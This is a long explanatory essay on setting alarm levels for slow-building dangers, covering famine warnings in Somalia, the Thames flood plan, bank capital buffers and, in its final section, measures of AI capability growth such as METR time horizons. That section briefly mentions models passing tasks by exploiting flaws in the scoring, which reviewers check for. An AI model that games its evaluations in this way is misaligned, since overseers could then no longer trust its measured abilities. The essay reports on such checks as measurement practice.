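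The council could run into the same problem. Suppose the pipeline has a 1% chance of bursting and doing 500 million worth of damage. The strong principle forbids the pipeline because nobody has shown that it is safe, and it also forbids pumping the well. The council does better to compare expected costs. The risk of a burst adds 5 million to the cost of prevention, so acting now costs 25 million. Waiting with half the harm at stake costs 0.3 × 75 million, or 22.5 million, so the new risk tips the decision towards waiting.

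Defenders of precaution reply that reliable probabilities are often missing, and that the principle was proposed for this reason. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when people can't assign trustworthy probabilities, care little about gains beyond a safe minimum, and could face disaster under the other options. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds that the version of the principle being used must be consistent, meaning that it can't also rule out the precaution it recommends.

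These replies answer Sunstein's objection, but the principle then no longer applies to every uncertain risk, and people will still disagree about which outcomes count as disasters. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophe, so the two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound.

*Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* suggests that the principle could also be used to cap a risky activity, with no changes to the cap allowed for a fixed period. When people can't tell at once that they have passed a tipping point, the plan that looks best to them today will not look best to them later, and a cap could hold them to their original decision. If they knew at once, they could keep to their best plan without a cap.

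### How often precaution has been a mistake

Opponents of precaution often say that it leads to expensive responses to dangers that never existed. The European Environment Agency has tried to check this claim. Its 2001 report *Late lessons from early warnings* told the history of asbestos and other hazards that authorities had mostly dealt with too late. Critics complained that the agency had picked only cases in which the warnings proved right.

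For the second volume, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 alleged cases of regulators acting on a false alarm. They concluded that only four were real false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu vaccinations, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In some, no authority had regulated anything.

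Hansen and Tickner began with a list of accusations, so their figure of four out of 88, or less than 5%, is the share of alleged false alarms that held up, not the share of all warnings that were false. It leaves out false alarms that nobody complained about and correct warnings that nobody disputed. The count also depends on how one classifies the doubtful cases. Some of the unsettled risks may yet prove harmless, and a warning that officials ignored and that came to nothing would be a false alarm by the definition used for indicators, though not by theirs. A fairer test would list warnings when people first issue them and follow every one for decades.

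The four cases also show that false alarms can do harm. The swine flu epidemic never came, but more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated against it, and some developed a paralysing nerve disorder linked to the vaccine. The saccharin alarm did much less harm. Warning labels stayed on sweeteners until 2000, after researchers had found that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people.

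Even an accurate count of false alarms wouldn't show how many of the decisions were wrong. If waiting would make half the harm unavoidable, the council is right to act now, even though the salt would level off on its own in seven cases out of ten.

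## Agreeing the response before the alarm

The council can work out which salt reading justifies a pipeline and still do nothing when it gets that reading. Governments and aid agencies have often acted late despite good warnings, and the Somali famine of 2011 is one of the best-documented cases.

### Eleven months of warnings

Forecasters at the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government's aid agency funded, saw the danger almost a year ahead. In August 2010 they predicted poor rains because of La Niña, a recurrent cooling of the Pacific, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). They soon added that herding families in southern and central Somalia, where little aid was likely to arrive, would probably go very short of food. The alerts continued as each rainy season failed:

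| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET forecasts poor rains |
| November 2010 | It issues its first food security alert |
| February and March 2011 | It issues two more alerts and calls aid agencies to meetings in Nairobi. The March warnings name famine |
| May 2011 | The second rainy season fails, and only afterwards do most agencies respond at scale |
| July 2011 | The United Nations declares famine in parts of southern Somalia |
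| After the declaration | Donors send large sums |

FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) counts 11 months of warnings before the declaration of famine in Somalia. A later study, reported in Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017), estimated that about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012, half of them children under five.

A famine declaration is a bad signal to wait for because it is a lagging indicator. Under the scale that United Nations agencies and aid groups use, an area is in famine only when hunger and malnutrition are extreme and at least 2 people in every 10,000 are dying each day, which is 200 deaths a day in a region of a million people. Donors who wait for a declaration have in effect set their alarm level at the danger threshold.

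*The 2011 famine in Somalia*, an article from ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, calls the warnings timely and robust. To explain the delay in responding, it mentions donors' trouble with forecasts given as probabilities and blames US anti-terrorism law, which kept aid out of the south, where the armed group al-Shabaab held much of the territory. Another ENN article suggests that the Arab Spring and the Japanese earthquake may have drawn attention away. Even Oxfam and Save the Children did not make the drought a corporate priority until late June and early July. Their 2012 report, *A Dangerous Delay*, advised agencies to act on warnings without waiting for certainty.

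Officials have a political incentive to wait, because they can blame a crisis on the drought but have to explain money wasted on one that never comes. Rob Bailey, who studied the delay for Chatham House, a London research institute, thought such incentives mattered a great deal. He found that responses to food emergencies across the Horn of Africa and the Sahel had been similarly late over three decades. The aid system had reacted mainly by investing in better warnings. "The technology has outpaced the response systems," the FEWS NET climatologist Chris Funk said in an article in Third World Resurgence.

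When famine threatened Somalia again in early 2017, donors sent money within months and no famine followed. Early money was not the only reason, because aid workers could also reach more of the country than in 2011 and send cash by mobile phone. A response can prevent a famine declaration and still come too late for many people. After several failed rainy seasons in a row, researchers estimated that Somalia had 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, although the United Nations never declared a famine.

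### What agreement in advance changes

The council needed three years to agree on its pipeline and eight to build it, so its warning had to come in year 14, at a salt level of 68. If the council agrees now to build the pipeline once the salt reaches a stated level, construction can start as soon as the warning comes. The warning can then wait until year 17, when the level is 74. This gives the council three more years of readings before it commits to building, and fewer false alarms.

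For the quantity that doubles every four months, removing the three months for deciding also cuts the total delay from nine months to six and raises the alarm level from 21% of the danger threshold to 35%.

Global Tipping Points describes an ideal warning system in which each distinct signal has its own decision procedure and everyone knows beforehand who takes over when it appears. The aid group Mercy Corps has worked on something similar for slow disasters. Rogers reports that its staff tried to define "decision gates", the points at which they move from watching a situation to warning about it and then to acting.

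An agreed response also needs money arranged in advance. In *anticipatory finance* schemes, a fund and a government or aid agency agree on a forecast level, a sum and a list of things to spend it on. The fund releases the money when a forecast passes that level.

One of the better evaluations covers the July 2020 floods in Bangladesh. A forecast about ten days ahead started the preparations, and a second one nearer the flood triggered the payments. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households before the water peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), by Ashley Pople and colleagues, compared these households with similar ones that had received nothing. It found that families with the cash were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

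Nobody assigned the payments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A flood is also a quick event with a clear forecast. Because droughts build up over seasons, it is much harder to say what would have happened if the same money had come later.

A trigger agreed in advance can miss a disaster, as happened with Malawi's drought insurance in the 2015–16 season. The government had bought the insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer that the African Union set up. The rains failed and about 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the insurer's computer model estimated that very few people were affected, so no payment was due. The model assumed that farmers grew a slow-maturing maize, when many had switched to a faster one that needed rain at a different time. After an investigation, the insurer agreed to pay about $8 million, which arrived in early 2017, long after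 people had needed it.

### The Thames plan, step by step

Unlike the aid agencies, London's flood planners had decades to prepare, but they did not know how much the sea would rise, and a wrong choice could waste billions. Between 2002 and 2009 the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, developed Thames Estuary 2100, a plan that postpones the largest decision without leaving it too late.

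Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world* describes how the planners began with the defences, asking how far the water would have to rise for each one to become inadequate, before they looked closely at any climate projection. The existing walls would fail at one level. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, would fall below its intended standard at another, and even an improved barrier would have an upper limit. At about 5 metres of sea level rise, protecting London in its present form would become difficult by any means.

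The planners then grouped possible measures into four packages, each suited to a different range of rises in extreme water levels. The mildest ended with improvements to the existing barrier and would cope with a rise of up to about 2.3 metres. The most drastic was a barrage, a permanently closed dam with locks for ships. The planners' best estimate was a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100, and their revised worst case was 2.7 metres, so the mildest package would be enough for the best estimate but not for the worst case.

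The planners didn't have to choose a route at once, because the early steps were the same on all of them. Raising walls and maintaining the barrier would be useful however much the sea rose, and would give the planners time to learn. They could also start on one route and switch to another if the water rose faster than expected. Repairing old structures to postpone building a new one costs money, but the appraisal found that the delay was worth the cost.

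For each measure, the planners set a threshold and required the work to be finished by the time it is reached. The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the exact values. The "1,000-year level" here is the water level with a 0.1% chance of being reached in any year, measured in metres above the zero height used on British maps.

| Measure | Threshold | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
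|---|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier by 30–60 cm | 1,000-year level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream by about 50 cm | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the barrier | 1,000-year level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |

Nobody can observe a 1,000-year level directly, so planners calculate it from average sea level, tides and storm models. But barrier closures are easy to count. The limit of 50 exists because overly frequent closures leave engineers too little time to maintain the gates. It applies to the long-run average, so the 50 closures in the single wet winter of 2013–14 did not count as a crossing.

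The decision has to come early enough to cover the *lead time* for planning and building before the threshold is reached. Suppose the rise is spread evenly over a century, at 9 millimetres a year in the best estimate and 27 in the worst case. If a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, as the existing defences did, people have to choose it when the 1,000-year level is 27 centimetres below the threshold in the best estimate, at 6.23 metres, or 81 centimetres below it in the worst case, at 5.69 metres. The trigger therefore depends on the speed of the rise as well as its height. For this reason, a diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* marks two decision points, one from the best estimate and one that allows for uncertainty.

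### What the reviews of the Thames plan changed

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The indicators include sea level, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes behind them. The first full update came in 2023.

London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the barrier kept its 2070 date because sea level had risen about as fast as planners expected. The deadline for the upstream walls moved from 2065 to 2050 because of the barrier's closures. A planner who tracked only sea level would have kept the 2065 deadline. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many possible futures for the barrier, with different sea levels, storm surges, river flows and improvements in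 forecasting. It also includes the slow cycles that make tides higher in some years than in others, which would increase the number of closures sooner than the average rise in sea level suggested.

The other large change, which was unrelated to the water, was an earlier date for choosing a future barrier. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the choice from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. Planners now allow 30 years from choice to working barrier, instead of 20. They also raised the time for planning the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so to meet a 2040 deadline, that planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

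The update also restored options. An earlier round of modelling had led the planners to drop storing flood water on marshes and to favour two of the barrier options. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options were much closer together, so the agency kept them all open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says that this requires rights to land for every option until someone chooses one, in an estuary where land is in great demand. The agency has marked out 4 square kilometres at one possible site and 7 at another.

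In August 2026, officials told the Financial Times that the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* puts the likely cost at £20 billion or more. Rosanes explains in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the gates have worn out faster because they have closed more often than expected. If the officials are right and the work takes 30 years, the decision should come sometime between 2020 and 2030. The plan's current decision date of 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years for the work.

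The Thames plan is still better than a single decision taken in 2010, because an engineer can now say which date has changed and what else has to change as a result. But the plan can't make ministers choose a barrier earlier. It is updated every ten years, and the next update would come in about 2033.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, turned this kind of planning into a general method. Planners list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal. This point is called an "adaptation tipping point", which requires no feedback in the system. Planners then draw something like a metro map, where each action is a line and each tipping point is a station where people must change lines. Some lines end early and some can't be reached from others, so the map shows which choices today would close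 off later ones.

The planners choose a preferred route, list what could make it fail and attach a response to each warning sign. They state each threshold as a condition, such as a 50-centimetre rise in sea level, and the date it is reached depends on the scenario. If the sea rises twice as fast, the dates come sooner, but the map of possible routes stays the same. The method works less well when several pressures interact or when nobody knows the condition at which an action fails.

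### A response that grows with the signal

The Thames measures are large and hard to adjust, but some responses can be made stronger or weaker by degrees. Bank supervisors have one in the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, linked it in 2010 to the credit-to-GDP gap, the measure of how far borrowing has run ahead of its trend. The guide rate is zero for gaps below 2 points and 2.5% for gaps above 10. In between,

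guide rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The rate is a share of a bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. A gap of 6 points gives a rate of 1.25%, so a bank with £100 billion of weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital. Supervisors normally give banks a year's notice of an increase, but can cut the rate at once.

A sliding scale reduces the harm from a wrong reading. If the true gap is 9 and the estimate is 10, the guide rate is too high by about 0.3 percentage points. With a single trigger at 10, the same error would set the rate at the full 2.5% instead of zero.

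The committee told national authorities, with good reason, to use the formula as a starting point and then apply judgement. The gap can widen in a recession simply because GDP falls, and it often stays high after a crisis begins, just when banks need to use the buffer. After a long boom, the trend is so high that the gap can be negative for years.

Britain had this last problem. Its gap was well below zero through the later 2010s, so the formula gave a rate of zero, which would have left nothing to release in a crisis. The Bank of England's policy committee raised the rate to 1% anyway and planned to go to 2%. On 11 March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain, it cut the rate to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

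Discretion worked less well where authorities chose not to act. Many countries still had a countercyclical capital buffer rate of zero when the pandemic began, and the United States has never activated the buffer. Since then, more authorities have chosen to hold a positive rate in normal times. By 2024, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden had settled on 2%, Ireland on 1.5% and Australia on 1%.

The credit gap missed the pandemic because no credit boom preceded it, and a different alarm level would not have helped. A permanent buffer protects against shocks that no indicator predicts, but it ties up capital in every year without a shock.

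### When a group doesn't know where the danger starts

The council can make its own decisions, but preventing many slow harms requires several parties to act together. Suppose ten towns draw on the same groundwater, and salt will ruin it unless they cut their pumping by 150 units in total. Each unit cut costs a town 1 million, and ruin would cost each town 30 million. If the other nine each cut 15 units, the tenth can pay 15 million to avoid losing 30 million. If it cuts even one unit less, the groundwater is ruined, so no town gains by cutting less than its share when the others cut theirs.

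Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. Each extra unit of cuts then lowers the chance of ruin by one percentage point. That is worth 3 million to the ten towns together but only 0.3 million to the town that pays 1 million for it, so each town does better by leaving the cuts to the others.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation by having 400 students play a game for money. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each player could pay up to 20 chips into a shared pool, and if the pool was too small, everyone in the group lost a large sum. When players knew that 150 chips were needed, most groups collected enough. When the requirement was a random number from 100 to 200, contributions fell sharply and groups almost always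 suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The players could also propose a group target and make pledges before they paid. Groups that didn't know the threshold still agreed on ambitious targets and then fell far short of them.

Better science would help only if it narrowed the uncertainty enough. In the example of the ten towns, a study that cut the range from 100 units to 50 would make one more unit worth 0.6 million to the town that pays for it, which is still less than the unit costs. The range would have to be narrower than 30 units for the town to gain by paying. In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

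The participants were students playing for small sums, and they had no way to punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments deal with each other repeatedly and can use trade or treaties to enforce a promise. Even so, the experiments suggest that a shared alarm level won't by itself encourage cooperation the way a known danger threshold does. Nothing terrible happens to the towns at a salt level of 70, so each still has a reason to let the others act first. An agreed trigger needs a consequence that doesn't depend on goodwill, such as pumping permits that shrink automatically or money that the towns have already paid into a common fund.

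### Automatic triggers or judgement

An automatic trigger speeds up the response, but it can also change what people do before any alarm. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a flood plain to explain this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to build there might announce that it will never pay for dams. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost, so people build anyway. The government ends up with houses all over the flood plain, even though each of its decisions was sensible when it was made.

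The coastal town has the same difficulty with its farmers. If they expect the council to relent when the salt reaches 70, they will keep planting crops that need a lot of water, and by then a pumping limit will ruin them. If they believe the limit is automatic, some will switch crops early and the limit will hurt less.

The main argument against automatic triggers is that whoever writes the rule can't foresee everything. The Malawian insurance failed because of a detail about maize, and the credit gap formula would have left Britain without a buffer. A rule also gives people a precise number to manipulate, as Chinese officials did with air pollution readings. A sharp trigger invites more manipulation than a sliding scale, because recording 69 instead of 71 can save the farmers a whole season's water.

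Discretion is just as open to pressure, though, and the pressure mostly favours delay. In Somalia, decision-makers had plenty of discretion and used it to wait. Stefan Dercon and Daniel Clarke argue in *Dull Disasters?* (2016) for settling the plan, the decision rule and the finance before a disaster, so that the response becomes routine instead of being negotiated afresh.

A sensible compromise is to make the response the default but let people stop it if they do so openly. The council could order its engineer to start building the pipeline at 74 unless a majority votes against it within two months and publishes its reasons. A faulty salt meter would then not commit the town to a pipeline, but councillors who merely preferred to wait would have to say so in public. In Malawi, the equivalent would have been a quick appeal against the model's result, with a deadline.

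The room left for judgement should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Extra measurements can start automatically at 50, since a false alarm wastes only a little of the engineer's time. The pumping limit can also be automatic because it is reversible. The pipeline is expensive and permanent, so a person should check the decision to build it, as long as the check fits into the lead time.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

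Officials often resist a low alarm level because they fear people will stop listening. The fear is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed and nearly all of it comes from storms.

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties in areas where different shares of warnings were false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Joseph Trainor and colleagues later found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though most residents had little idea how often local warnings had been wrong.

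False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents in 1996, after two hurricanes had threatened South Carolina but come ashore in North Carolina. Few cited the earlier false alarm as a reason for their response to the next evacuation order. An evacuation order comes with days of news coverage, so people can see why officials were worried, while a tornado siren leaves only minutes to decide.

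Planners can account for a loss of trust when they choose an alarm level. In the earlier banking example, the middle level caught 32 of 40 crises and the high level caught 20. If people always obeyed the high-level alarms, the middle level would still prevent more crises as long as people obeyed more than 20 of every 32 of its alarms, or about 63%. An effect as large as the one Simmons and Sutter found would probably not reverse the choice, though nobody has measured how often people obey an alarm that sounds once in a decade.

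How officials word a warning may matter more than how many false alarms they issue. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Slightly reducing false alarms hardly changed how often the volunteers followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions. The council could likewise announce a 35% chance that salt levels are rising. If the levels then stop rising, residents will have less reason to think the engineer was wrong.

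## Measuring the growth of AI capabilities

AI capability has no natural unit and no agreed danger threshold, whereas the engineer in the coastal town measures salt in fixed units and knows that the water becomes undrinkable at 100. Researchers have therefore had to construct their own indicators, and they have revised them several times while the trend was under way.

The chain from driver to harm also helps to sort indicators of AI progress. The drivers include spending on computing power, the work of human researchers and, increasingly, the work that AI does on AI research. The state is what AI systems can do, and most published indicators are meant to measure it. The impact is what happens when people use the systems, from finished work to accidents and misuse. Unlike salt in a well, AI capability can strengthen its own drivers, because better systems can speed up the research that produces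 the next ones.

### From human working time to a time horizon

The best-known indicator is the *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and models are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete.

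METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. It estimates the length when it has no reliable times. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes that the model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

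Next, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β describes how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β roughly 0.6. With these values, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The chance is 80% for tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so a model with a "12-hour time horizon" still fails about one in five tasks of that length.

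The last step is to plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale they lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole record since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate depends on the starting date, as it does for sea level.

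Suppose a planner is worried about AI that can do month-long tasks, or about 160 working hours. Starting from 12 hours, that is 3.7 doublings away:

| Doubling time | Time from 12 to 160 hours |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 24 months |
| 131 days | 16 months |
| 89 days | 11 months |

A response that takes 18 months to agree on and carry out would be ready in time only at the slowest of the three rates.

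The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, moved the tests to new software and covered fewer models, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time is compatible with the old one, since it falls within the old estimate's 95% range of 129 to 211 days, but a planner who switched to it would expect about four months' less notice.

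### The ceiling problem

To find the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. As models improve, METR runs out of tasks they can't do.

When models can answer nearly all the questions on an ordinary test, their scores bunch up near the top. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so there is little room left to improve. The time horizon has no maximum score, so it keeps rising, but its range of uncertainty widens.

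| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Cotra adds that the tests included 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

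If horizons double every 131 days, a horizon of 5.3 hours would take 21 months to reach 160 hours, while one of 66 hours would take less than 6 months. Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon therefore mattered at least as much to a planner as uncertainty about the growth rate.

The range is so wide because the tests could barely distinguish a model from one with twice its horizon. By a rough calculation with β at 0.6, doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the expected success rate on tasks of 8 to 30 hours by only about 10 percentage points. METR had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and if a model simply passes or fails each one, chance alone typically moves its success rate on them by about 9 points. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours.

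How METR analyses the results also matters more near the ceiling. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. A researcher at METR then recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 in several other defensible ways:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
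| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Most of the alternatives lower the estimate, though even the lowest is just inside the published range. The second row shortens the model's horizon even though it gives the model a better record on easy tasks. This is because unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. With no tasks over 30 hours, there is little data on long tasks to correct this.

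The human times are another weak point, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The researcher calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. Most of the longest listed times are probably overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are.

The growth rate of the time horizon is less sensitive to these errors than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. For now,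 a trigger based on how fast the horizon is growing would be safer than one set at a particular number of hours.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR did not add longer tasks until its update of 20 November. If the earlier trend held, the time horizon of the leading models roughly tripled in those six months. During that time, anyone who had set an alarm level at 40 hours had no reliable way to tell from the chart whether a model had reached it.

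METR could not have solved this quickly. It pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of their normal work. The time needed to build harder tests is part of the detection delay. If new tasks take eight months to prepare and the horizon doubles every four months, work on them has to start when the horizon is a quarter of the ceiling. With a 16-hour ceiling, that is a horizon of 4 hours, close to GPT-5's in August 2025.

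A harder problem, raised by Cotra, is that the time horizon of individual AI agents might stop indicating what they can do together. A person debugging a program for an hour can't usefully share the work with ten others, but a team can divide up a month-long project. So if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, groups of them might manage much longer projects. She doubts this would work fully, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Even so, an alarm level set at several months of work might be too high.

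### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

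Results were weaker where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR also rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. This rating seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but the best designs are probably now close to being useful.

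Judgment may well be what limits AI's contribution to research, so a planner would like to know how fast AI's judgment is improving. Nobody has a doubling time for it, and Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to stay difficult to establish. Applying the doubling time for software tasks to judgment would be a guess.

### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It can therefore keep measuring progress after models have reached the highest possible score on any single benchmark.

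The technique comes from school examinations, where it allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown ability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best match all the scores at once. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170, and a is 0.1 for both. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, and a model with an ability of 170 should score 88% and 50%. Results from models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. Analysts can then compare a new model tested only on the harder benchmark with an old one tested only on the easier one.

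The ECI doesn't need human working times, which removes one of the largest sources of error in the time horizon. But its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and nobody can say what a model scoring 180 could do. A planner could use the index to detect a change of pace, but would struggle to choose a danger threshold on it.

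The single score also hides differences between skills, as combined indicators usually do. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. The software score is probably more relevant to anyone watching for AI that can speed up AI research.

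Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capabilities for a change of pace. It fitted several kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all clearly accelerated. A pair of straight lines described the data best, with progress two to three times as fast among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

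The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them, and AI companies have deliberately targeted both. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law. The models have really improved at these tasks, but they may have improved less at others.

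### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on research is to have some people work with AI and others without it. METR did this with experienced software developers between February and June 2025, and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results were unreliable. More and more developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate AI's effect.

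METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared two AI models by randomly assigning participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for adjusting an AI model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

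Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, and no one has to work without AI. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results into a running series, though the errors would compound. The pilot used only one task, which had an easily measured result. It shows how much a newer model helps people optimise a program, but not how much it helps with other parts of research, such as deciding which programs are worth writing.

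Companies can easily count code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his calculation.

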